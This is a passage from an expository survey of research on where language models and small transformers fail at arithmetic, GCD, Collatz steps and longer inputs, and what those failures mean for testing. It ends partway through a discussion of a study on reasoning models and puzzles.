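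The difference matters to a tester because separately memorized rules can have gaps between them, whereas a rotation works for any pair of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, and found that 3, 13, 23 and so on fell roughly where the helix predicted. This would be unlikely if the model had memorized each number separately.

### Rough sizes and exact digits

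Anthropic's researchers traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Using the method described in *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model and followed the calculation through it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit exactly. Roughly speaking, the first gives "about 92", the second gives "ends in 5", and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

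A mechanism like this should produce errors of exactly ten when its rough estimate is too far off, and GPT-J does make such errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of its wrong numerical answers to two-digit sums were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. They suspected faulty carrying, but the answers that were ten too low were no more likely than others to come from sums that needed a carry. They attributed the errors to the last stage of the calculation, which also gives high scores to the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer.

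### Errors near carry boundaries

Carrying does cause errors in some other models. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. This model writes one digit per token, starting from the left, so it needs to know what each column will receive from the columns to its right before it has written them. If the next column adds up to 14 and the one after that to 11, the amount on its way is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The researchers propose that the model estimates this amount with some random error and then rounds down. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the true amount and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error, the chance of a wrong carry is

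$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The data fitted this curve fairly well with $\sigma$ at about 0.05. At 1.51 the formula gives practically no chance of a wrong carry. At 1.90 the chance is 2%, and at 1.98 it is 34%.

Other results also point to the carry as the source of errors. At the digit position that the researchers analysed most closely, 93% of the errors were off by one. They trained small networks to read the column sum and the carry from the model's internal state, then used these readings to correct its output, which made 86.7% of digits correct. Supplying the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern of errors near the boundaries, and frontier models also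 make carry errors.

A tester can compute in advance where these failures will occur, but they don't amount to patchy competence. The formula gives an error rate that rises steeply but continuously near the boundary and never exceeds 50% when $\sigma$ is 0.05. The slope flattens as the task gets harder. With five numbers to add, $\sigma$ rose to about 0.25, which gives an error rate of nearly 5% even midway between boundaries. The same mechanism can therefore produce concentrated failures on one task and widespread failures on a slightly harder one.

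### From heuristics to failure regions

The model does arithmetic with many narrow rules, each covering a limited set of inputs. Its failures therefore cluster on inputs that no rule covers, so random tests miss them.

Nikankin and colleagues' experiments support the claim that these models contain many neurons with limited roles, each of which affects the answer. It is less clear whether the neurons are separate rules or parts of one procedure, as the helix shows.

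Each rule covers a limited set of problems, but the set is often large. A rule that applies when the first number is even covers half of all problems. Together, the rules can cover every case. Any whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 when divided by 5, so a model with a rule for each remainder has no gap there. Nikankin and colleagues found a different kind of gap, in which a rule failed to activate on some of the problems it should have covered.

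The argument is weakest where it infers from a model's limited rules that its failures will cluster. The researchers tested this by comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. If failures came from a shortage of rules, fewer relevant neurons should have contributed to the wrong answers, but on average more did. Their total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker, however. With only 100 problems and a slight difference, this is weak evidence for any particular cause of failure, and it doesn't show that failures occur where no rule applies.

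The total push towards the correct answer is also only half the story. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i(x)$ on problem $x$ and adds $v_i(r)$ to the score of answer $r$ for each unit of activation, then, leaving aside the rest of the network, the model gives the correct answer $r$ only if

$$\sum_i h_i(x)\,v_i(r) > \sum_i h_i(x)\,v_i(r')$$

for every wrong answer $r'$. The failure analysis measured the left side. A problem with many active rules could still go wrong because some of them favour a rival answer, which might explain why the failed problems had more rules.

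Overlapping rules can spread failures out. Imagine that ten rules cover every problem, that each fails to fire on a random tenth of them, and that the model needs at least seven to fire. It will fail on 1.3% of problems, and these will have nothing in common. Now take a class of problems for which some of the ten rules don't exist:

| Rules missing for the class | Failure rate in the class |
|---|---|
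| None | 1.3% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 19% |
| Three | 52% |
| Four | 100% |

A bag of heuristics can therefore produce scattered failures, a moderately weak region or a region of certain failure, depending on how much the rules overlap. In the removal experiments, the closest real test, deleting a whole rule left accuracy at about 66% on the problems that rule covered, which makes them a failure region but one far from near-certain failure.

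Failures can also cluster for reasons other than a missing rule. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the same 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It got 97% right as Python code, 75% as plain sums and 65% as word problems. For problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but got wrong as plain sums, the researchers then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

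So the neurons needed for the answer were there, but the plain sum hadn't activated them properly. The repair worked partly because the copied activations came from late in a correct run and already contained the answer, so it doesn't show what went wrong earlier. Still, a tester who used only Python code would have overestimated the model's ability to multiply, although the rules for multiplying were much the same in every format.

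Whether random tests miss the failures depends on how rare the failing region is. Of all the subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and a result of at least zero, 9.3% have a result between 150 and 180. If the model failed on all of these, a random test of 100 subtractions from the full set would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of including none of them. Subtractions of a number from itself make up only 0.66%, and a test of 100 would miss them about half the time. Rules that cover broad ranges or common remainders leave gaps that random tests easily hit, so the failures they are likely to miss come from rules for unusual cases, or from unusual combinations of common ones. In the carry experiments, a random test would easily have found failures, since Qwen3-4B got only 28% of its long sums entirely right.

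### Older models and single-step answers

Two of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues examined were poor at subtraction. GPT-J got 9% of problems right and Pythia-6.9B got 4%, compared with 96% for Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely. They also built their circuits from problems that the models answered correctly, so the circuits describe how the models succeed. This method could easily miss a separate mechanism that takes over on unusual inputs and causes failures.

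The results depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently, because the methods people learn at school also handle digits separately. This may partly explain why carrying mattered in Qwen3-4B but not in GPT-J, though the models were also tested on very different sums.

People also chose the types of rule, and a neuron's label can change with the format of the problem. Only 31% of the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats received exactly the same labels in each. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) states that its methods don't uniquely identify how models compare measurements. A set of heuristics can predict a model's answers well even if the model computes them in another way.

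These studies concern answers that a model gives without writing out any working. A model that reasons in writing can split a long sum into single columns and check the result, so its failures depend on both which steps it writes and how it carries them out. Tracing a model's internal computation has so far been of little help in studying written reasoning. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that understanding each circuit took a few hours of human effort, and that the method would need to improve before it could handle thousands of words of reasoning.

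## Small models trained on tasks whose structure is known

To find out exactly where a model fails, a researcher can train a small one on a task from pure mathematics. A computer can generate unlimited inputs of any kind and work out the right answer to each. The researcher also chooses the training data, and mathematical theory supplies natural classes of input, such as all numbers that need the same number of steps. The studies of arithmetic inside language models started from the rules and had to infer where the models would fail. With small models, researchers can start from the failures, as Bhatia did with the 15 puzzle, and map them far more completely.

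### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 8 and 12 it is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict it for random pairs of numbers up to a million. The models read and wrote numbers as strings of digits, and he trained separate models for different number bases. (Everyday notation is base 10. Binary, or base 2, uses only the digits 0 and 1.)

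He gave each model two tests. One consisted of 100,000 random pairs, and the other had about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. The base-10 model got 84.7% of the random pairs right, but on the balanced test it got only 13 of the 100 divisors right. The results differ so much because small divisors dominate random pairs. The probability that two random numbers have the greatest common divisor $k$ is

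$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

so it is 1 for about 61% of pairs, 2 for 15%, and 100 for only 0.006%.

Three rules predict nearly all of the model's answers, including the wrong ones:

1. The model gives the same answer to all pairs that have the same greatest common divisor.
2. It is right only for a short list of divisors, all built from the primes that divide the base. For base 10, the list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.
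3. For any other pair, it answers with the largest number on the list that divides the correct answer. If the correct answer is 15 it says 5, if it is 30 it says 10, and if it is 3, 7 or 21 it says 1.

Charton's explanation is that the model looks at the last digits of the numbers. In base 10 the last digit shows whether a number is divisible by 2 or 5, but not by 3, so accuracy depends on the base. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the model scored 96.8% on random pairs and got 38 divisors right. In base 11 it scored 61.8% and got two divisors right, 1 and 11. A program that always answered 1 would score about 61%. A larger network didn't help. In base 30, one with under 300,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

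Not all of these failure regions are rare. Pairs with greatest common divisor 3 make up 6.8% of random pairs, and the base-10 model fails on all of them. A random test of 100 pairs would include about seven, so the tester would see failures but would have to group the results by correct answer to notice that the model always fails when the answer is 3.

The training data mattered as much as the base. When numbers are drawn evenly from 1 to a million, 90% of them are above 100,000, so training rarely includes an easy pair like 6 and 9. When Charton used a mix with as many one-digit as six-digit numbers, the base-10 model got 48 divisors right instead of 13, and its accuracy on random pairs rose to 97.6%. When he also made large divisors more common in training, it got 65 divisors right, but its accuracy on random pairs fell to 94.3%, so the model would have looked worse on the random test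 alone.

When all 100 divisors were made equally common, a base-10 model's accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4% over three successive rounds of training, each with 300,000 examples, while the number of divisors it predicted correctly stayed at 14 or 15. The model still sorted pairs into the same classes, but it kept changing its answer for each class. For example, it answered 1 for all pairs whose greatest common divisor was 1, 3, 7 or 9, and two rounds later it answered 73 for all of them. A list of the classes that a model fails on can therefore go out of date after a little more training, even if the classes stay the same.

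### The long Collatz step

The divisor task has few common answers, so a model can do well by sorting inputs into a few groups. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a task with millions of different answers. It comes from the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$. A *long Collatz step* starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again.

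For 27, the example in Charton's slides on the study, the step goes

$$27 \to 41 \to 62 \to 31.$$

The odd rule turns 27 into 41 and 41 into 62. Since 62 is even, it is halved to 31, and the halving stops there because 31 is odd. The calculation has two loops, and their lengths vary with the starting number. Here the first has length $k=2$ and the second has length $k'=1$.

Anyone who knows the two lengths can skip the intermediate numbers. Because $(3n+1)/2+1=\tfrac32(n+1)$, each use of the odd rule multiplies $n+1$ by 3/2. The result of the whole step is therefore

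$$\kappa(n)=\frac{\left(\tfrac32\right)^k(n+1)-1}{2^{k'}}.$$

For 27, this gives $28\times\tfrac94=63$, then $63-1=62$, and finally $62/2=31$.

The researchers trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. They tested each model on 100,000 others. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It rose in jumps during training, levelling off at the same values in different bases (about 25%, 37%, 55%, 71% and 81% for odd bases).

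The reason for the jumps became clear when the researchers sorted the test numbers by their remainder on division by powers of 2. An odd number leaves one of eight remainders on division by 16, and all eight are equally common. The base-11 model had almost perfect accuracy on three of these classes and almost none on the other five:

| Remainder on division by 16 | Binary ending | First loop ($k$) | Second loop ($k'$) | Accuracy of base-11 model |
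|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 1001 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 11 | 1011 | 2 | 1 | 96.6% |
| 7 | 0111 | 3 | 1 or more | 0.9% |
| 13 | 1101 | 1 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0101 | 1 | 3 or more | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0011 | 2 | 2 or more | under 0.1% |
| 15 | 1111 | 4 or more | 1 or more | under 0.1% |

The average of the eight figures is 37%, the model's overall accuracy. Each class is nearly homogeneous, so a few items from each would be enough to tell the good classes from the bad. But the tester has to sort by the right property. Odd numbers have the same mix of remainders on division by 16 whatever their last decimal digit, so a tester who sorted by that digit would find about 37% accuracy in every group and might conclude that the model was equally mediocre everywhere.

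### Why the classes match loop lengths

The length of the first loop is the number of 1s at the end of the starting number in binary. For example, 27 is 11011, which ends in two 1s, so the odd rule applies twice.

The length of the second loop also depends on the binary ending, though less obviously. A number that ends in 01 has the form $4m+1$, and the odd rule applies to it only once, giving $6m+2$. One halving then gives $3m+1$. If $m$ is even, the starting number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 8, as in the first two rows of the table. The result $3m+1$ is then odd and the step is finished, so both loops have length 1. If $m$ is odd, the halving continues, and the next binary digit determines whether it stops after the second halving. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last $k+k'+1$ binary digits always determine both lengths.

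They also proved that a fraction $1/2^{k+k'}$ of odd numbers has the pair of lengths $(k, k')$. This explains the levels at which accuracy paused. Numbers with lengths (1, 1) make up 25% of odd numbers. Adding (2, 1) gives 37.5%, adding (1, 2) and (3, 1) gives 56.25%, and adding the next three pairs gives about 72%. At each jump, a model had learned one or more new pairs of lengths.

Because the classes come from the task, models with different notation fail on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 models were each right about 82% of the time, and on 100,000 numbers, one model was right and the other wrong only 2% of the time. If their failures had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 30%. But in the divisor study, the failing classes depended on the base, so a tester can't assume in advance whether two models share their weak classes.

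### Correct calculations with the wrong loop length

The wrong answers also follow a pattern. Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures, the model does the right calculation with the wrong loop length. For 13, a small example of its class, the correct step is 13 → 20 → 10 → 5, with two halvings. The base-11 model has learned only one halving for such numbers, so it gives the equivalent of 10. In most odd-base models, about 70% of the wrong answers were the correct answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2. When the first loop was longer than any the model had learned, the model usually used the longest one it had learned and halved once.

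The researchers conclude that the models learned deep mathematical properties of the problem rather than shallow shortcuts. If they are right, patchy competence doesn't imply that a model has learned shallow rules. The training examples included no explicit information about loops or binary endings, yet the models' successes and failures both fit the formula. As soon as a model could recognize a new pair of lengths, it did the arithmetic for that pair almost perfectly.

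But none of the models learned a procedure that works for every number, which the researchers call disappointing. They say each model learned a collection of functions, one for each pair of lengths. A rule such as "if the number ends in 1011 in binary, use lengths 2 and 1" is exact and mathematically sophisticated, but it would count as a heuristic because it applies only to a limited pattern of inputs. The study is good evidence against shallow rules, but it doesn't rule out a collection of narrow ones. The researchers also examined only inputs and outputs, so different internal mechanisms could fit the results.

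It is unclear how the odd-base models recognize binary endings. Doing so should require a calculation on all the digits, which is hard for transformers. Of 108 separate models trained just to convert numbers from one base to another, only 8 reached 98% accuracy. Odd-base models trained only to predict the two loop lengths reached at most 25% accuracy, by always answering 1 and 1. People would expect both tasks to be easier than the full step.

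### Failures of the most accurate models

The base-32 model got 99.7% of the random numbers right but failed on every number ending in ten or more 1s in binary. Only one odd number in 512 ends this way, yet these numbers accounted for 212 of the model's 265 errors. A random test of 100 numbers would include none of them 82% of the time, and a test of 1,000 would include none 14% of the time.

Performance declined gradually at the edge of the failure region, but over so few inputs that a random test would hardly ever show it. The base-24 model never succeeded on numbers with a first loop of length 11 or more, but it got 43% right when the length was 10. When the length was 9, it got most numbers right if one halving was enough and most wrong if two were needed.

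The scoring also affects how bad these failures look. Unlike the weaker models, the best ones rarely made a clear mistake about loop length. In base 24, 93% of their wrong answers were within 3% of the correct one, and on average about half the digits were right. The study's exact scoring counts all these wrong answers as failures, but a user who needed only a rough answer would see very few failures.

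Training more on the rare classes fixed the problem for many divisors, but results were mixed when Charton and Narayanan made long first loops as common in training as short ones. The base-24 model rose from 99.7% to 100%, but the base-32 model fell from 99.8% to 93.9%, and the odd-base models dropped to almost zero. The odd-base models seem to need a large majority of easy cases to start learning.

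More data can help only if a model can use what it learns. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado (2026) trained models on a single Collatz step. After 2,000 rounds of training, she could tell with 99.7% accuracy whether a number was even from the internal state of a model's input half, but the model got only 38% of its answers right. Retraining the output half while keeping a fully trained input half fixed gave 97.6% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for training both together. Failure on a class of items therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information it needs.

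### Small average errors and rare histories

The networks that Tsiokos trained to track a hidden switch gave messier results, with a tiny average error but some badly wrong predictions. Each board places four weights in five slots, and only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 1 or less makes the board "low" and turns the switch off, a total of 2 or more makes it "high" and turns the switch on, and anything in between is neutral and leaves the switch alone. When the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and when it is on, the probabilities of low and high swap.

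After a run of neutral boards, the network has to remember the last non-neutral board. Tsiokos tested this with 576 constructed histories, each a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. In ordinary sequences, eight neutral boards in a row follow a given board only about once in 65,000 times, so errors on such runs barely affect the average. A prediction that gets the switch completely wrong adds 0.25 bits of error. An average error of 0.0003 bits would therefore allow about one such mistake in every 830 predictions, if all the others were perfect.

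On these histories, a predictor that read the current board perfectly but had no memory would have been off by at most 0.188 in total variation distance, compared with about 0.25 for the networks at their worst.

Tsiokos checked a separate group of three networks on all 24,435 possible boards to locate individual errors. The networks misread 58, 328 and 87 boards, so the number of misreadings varied greatly with the training seed. All but 40 of the 473 misreadings fell in narrow bands around the two cutoffs, though these bands contain only 3.8% of the boards. Even the worst network misread only 31% of the boards in the bands, so the bands are a failure region but far from a homogeneous class.

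Some of the errors come from the form in which the networks receive information. Networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards when they received the exact slot totals with a separate input for each possible value, but 317, 121 and 10 when they received the same totals as ordinary numbers. The training data were identical, so missing data can't explain the difference.

Other failures remain unexplained. Tsiokos examined 162 selected histories and found 42 on which the network's prediction was too far off. The network had also misread the current board in 20 of these, and its memory was at fault in three, but he couldn't explain the other 19. Some networks that received the exact totals also failed at least one of his tests. His networks had only about 40,000 parameters, he used three training seeds per condition, and all the tasks belonged to one family.

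### From small models to general ones

A general language model differs from these small models in its size, its training data and how it reads numbers, and it has learned many tasks at once. Any of these differences could change where it fails.

The most direct comparison suggests that specific failures often don't carry over between small and large models. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave the same tasks to small transformers trained from scratch and to five large language models with written reasoning switched off. The small transformers learned to tell whether most of the digits in a binary string were 1s, and to look up the item at a given position in a list. The large models failed at both when the inputs were long. But the large models could check whether a network diagram contained a given connection, which the small ones couldn't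 learn to do. By the researchers' standard, the small and large models had different results on 6 of the 17 kinds of task that both attempted, and both failed 10 of the other 11.

Results may not carry over between small models. Gomezjurado's models failed completely in binary, whereas Charton and Narayanan's scored about 97% in binary on the longer and seemingly harder step. She also took the input half of a model trained on the Collatz task and trained a new output half to find greatest common divisors. The combined model reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a model trained from scratch. The reverse transfer reached 9.5%, compared with 86.1% from scratch. The two tasks present their inputs differently, which may account for part of these gaps.

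Internal mechanisms have a better record of carrying over from small networks to general language models. The Clock method of addition did so, as *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters represent numbers in a way that almost perfectly reveals their remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. Models that read decimal numbers pick out the same properties as Charton's base-10 model. This makes it reasonable to test divisibility by 3 or 7 separately in a large model, but it doesn't show that the model will fail there.

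Small tasks can also point to weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to check predictions from artificial tasks given to models with under 100 million. The predictions largely held, but they were about which network designs work better, not which inputs a given model fails on. Some designs that matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks couldn't reliably find a person's birth year in a text of about 500 tokens. None of the models reliably beat guessing on two-step questions, such as learning that one person was born in the same year as another and then looking up that year. Without background text, the best transformers got about half of these questions right, compared with a third for guessing, but adding 500 tokens of it removed most of this advantage.

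All of these models had to answer without writing out their working. A model that reasons in writing could do a long Collatz step one line at a time, checking whether each number is odd or even, and wouldn't need to know the loop lengths in advance. When Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) solved most of their tasks with inputs of up to 128 items. Its remaining failures included binary addition. The Collatz classes are unlikely to show where a model like this fails, but the properties behind the small models' failures, such as the number of repeated steps or closeness to a cutoff, are still worth testing.

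## Accuracy on inputs longer than those in training

Length is one of the easiest properties for a tester to vary. A correct method of addition works for numbers of any length, whereas rules fitted to sums of up to 40 digits may fail at 41. If a model stays accurate on inputs longer than any in its training data, which researchers call *length generalization*, it has probably learned something close to a general method. Random items of the training lengths can't replace this test, because they never include longer inputs.

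A failure on long inputs is harder to interpret. The model may lack a general method, misread an unfamiliar layout, make one slip in a long calculation, or run out of space for its answer.

### Odd and even

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues trained Google language models with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The models were almost perfect on strings of the training lengths, up to about 20 digits, but did badly on longer ones, and model size made little difference.

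The researchers then kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of 1s. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones got all such strings right. Outside that range, accuracy switched between 0% and almost 100%, because the models tended to give one fixed answer when a string had many more 1s than 0s and another when it had many more 0s. If the fixed answer for strings with many more 1s is "even", it is right for 22, 24 and 26 ones and wrong for 23, 25 and 27. A tester who tried only even counts would see a perfect score, even though the model was giving the same answer every time.

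Another measure of length therefore mattered more than the number of characters. In a second task, the models had to work out the final value of a variable in a short program. They did well on programs with more lines than those in training, provided the longest chain of variables that depended on one another was no longer than in training.

Training the models to write down a running tally didn't fix their errors on strings longer than those in training, where the tally went wrong even in its early steps. A model with 128 billion parameters did much better when its prompt included a few short worked examples, and it could then track up to 20 coin flips with fair accuracy.

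### Lining up the digits

Adding longer numbers is also difficult because the model must find which digits to add together. Transformers usually track the order of tokens with a *position encoding*, a set of numbers that marks where each token is. Some encodings have a separate marker for each position, and the markers beyond the training length remain untrained. Others mark the distance between two tokens, but the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers being added. If each digit and the plus sign take one token each, matching digits are 41 tokens apart in a sum of two 40-digit numbers and 51 apart in a sum of two 50-digit numbers. A model that learned to look back 41 tokens would therefore find the wrong digit in the longer sum.

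In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers will do less accurately when inputs are longer than those in training. They designed RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and a program can compare positions or step to the next one but can't do other arithmetic with them. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only at the training lengths.

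Their experiments fitted the conjecture. Short programs exist for counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeats. Models trained to count sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 150, though a model trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all. The researchers could find no short program for addition, for the odd-or-even task, or for copying a list with repeats. On addition and the odd-or-even task, models did no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

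Changing the format made addition much easier. The researchers put the same letter before digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7, and a model can find the right digit by looking for its letter. They also reversed the answer, to b1a9, so the model writes the units first and can carry as it goes, instead of working out every carry before writing the first digit.

Models with the letters could add random numbers longer than those in training whether or not the answer was reversed. The researchers then tested sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619. Most models with reversed answers still succeeded on 50-digit sums once they had trained on more than 40 digits, but models that wrote answers in the usual order failed. For a carry to travel from the units to the front, every other column must add up to exactly 9, which has about a one in ten chance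 in each column. Random 50-digit sums will almost never include such a case, so a tester who used only random sums would have rated the two formats equally good at generalizing. After later training on a mix with many long carry chains, models could also handle these sums in the usual order.

Changing the network can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a design that runs the same layers more times when a problem needs more steps. This design generalized better to longer inputs than the others it was compared with.

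### Variation between training seeds

A few months later, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, went much further with addition. They trained models with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on sums of up to 100. They kept the letters and the reversed answers, and added a position encoding called FIRE. It puts the distance between two tokens and the current length on a logarithmic scale, then divides the first by the second, so the result stays between 0 and 1 however long the sum is. During training they drew position numbers at random from a wider range than the sums needed, so that large position numbers would not be new to the model.

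The best of ten models got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. All ten were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random starting values of the network. They were all perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. In the researchers' error analysis of ten runs at 100 digits, two got almost nothing right. Another experiment combined three sets of starting values with five orderings of the data. The ordering also made a large difference, although some starting values gave good results with every ordering. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, while accuracy at the training lengths hardly moved.

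A best-of-ten result shows that a training method can succeed, but not how reliably. Even if only one run in ten succeeded, ten runs would have a 65% chance of including at least one success. Similarly, if a fifth of runs fail, a researcher who trains one model has an 80% chance of seeing no problem, and would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Researchers evaluating a training method therefore need to sample seeds as well as items. Someone choosing a finished commercial model has only one seed to test, but should repeat the long items when the company retrains the model, because the new version could match the old one on ordinary items and still differ on long ones.

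Training on longer sums helped more than proportionally:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums handled well |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

A network ten times larger brought no consistent improvement.

### How long the training inputs need to be

By 2025, theorists had proved that for a certain class of tasks, an idealized learner will generalize to every length once its training inputs are long enough, but the proof didn't give that length. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first estimates, for simplified transformers with one or two layers. They argue that for any long input, one can construct a short input on which the trained model and the correct model each behave almost as they do on the long input. If the two models agree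 on all short inputs, they must then nearly agree on long ones. A bound of this kind can't exist if long inputs contain symbols that never appear in short ones.

In a result for one-layer models, the required length of training inputs grows with the number of symbols, the size of the network's weights and the accuracy wanted. Once inputs are long enough for the model's attention to settle on a few kinds of token, halving the permitted error quadruples the bound on this length. In experiments, error rose as test inputs got longer and then reached a plateau, which was lower for models trained on longer inputs.

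*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for transformers in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be to guarantee accuracy on longer ones, even with only two layers. The necessary length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed precision, as real ones do, a computable bound exists, but in the worst case it is exponential in the size of the program the model has to learn.

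These results also limit what testers can learn, because they concern the shortest input on which two programs differ. A wrong program can agree with the right one on every input up to an enormous length, and a tester who had checked all those inputs would still not know which program the model had learned. Particular tasks may be far easier to test than this worst case.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the length of training strings trades off against their number. For $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols from an alphabet of $s$, they proved that with high probability the error rate on strings of any greater length is at most

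$$\frac{\rho B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K)=\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}(K,\tfrac1s)\ge C\right].$$

Here $B$ grows with the size of the models, $\rho$ is $s/(s-1)$, and $C$ is a length such that any difference between the trained model and the correct one shows up on some string no longer than $C$. $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/s$. It is included because a random string only sometimes contains the symbols that reveal a difference. With two symbols and $C=10$, $a(K)$ is about 0.001 for strings of 10 symbols and 0.59 for strings of 20, so doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed about 600-fold.

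One of their test tasks shows why. The model has to tell whether a string contains every letter of its alphabet. With 15 letters, only about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with 78% of strings of length 60. In experiments with ten seeds, training on longer strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed. The theory assumes an idealized learner and no position encoding, and its constants are too large to give a usable figure for a real model. But the same problem affects testing, since a tester who used only short random strings would hardly ever see whether the model can recognize a complete alphabet.

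### Two-digit models on three-digit sums

A longer input usually differs from a shorter one in several ways. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, separated some of these differences for tiny transformers trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. ("OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data.) These sums contain every combination of two digits and a carry, so a failure on three-digit sums can't be due to a combination missing from training. Testing on a random fifth of the sums, held back from training, would show little, because a simple table of digit rules taken from the rest is enough to answer them all correctly.

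The numbers had leading zeros, as in the training example 49+07=056. The basic model got 92% of such sums right. When Shintani rewrote the same sums in a three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Only the layout had changed, so it caused the failure. Other position encodings didn't help. Including the new layout in training raised accuracy on that layout to 44% but lowered it to 59% on the original, and the model still failed on sums of true three-digit numbers.

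The models next had trouble with the hundreds digit. In a two-digit sum, this digit is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't, and the models kept using it as a carry marker even where it should have been an ordinary digit. For sums with no carry into the hundreds, examples aimed at this mistake raised the share with the top two digits right from almost zero to 69%, while the same amount of extra familiar data made almost no difference. But only 3% of the full answers were right, because the models now attached the wrong lower digits to the correct upper ones. Examples that taught the upper and lower digits together raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31% to 42% for a control group. In a larger version, when the top digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit.

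The models were very small, and the order of the stages partly reflects the order in which Shintani made the repairs. Still, a tester who compared only 49+07 with 289+173 would have seen accuracy drop from 92% to zero and couldn't have told which of these problems caused the drop.

### The dispute over puzzles of growing size

The same difficulty has arisen with much larger models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to list the moves that solve four kinds of puzzle. As the researchers made the puzzles steadily bigger, accuracy declined gradually and then collapsed to zero. Near the collapse, the models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers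 concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

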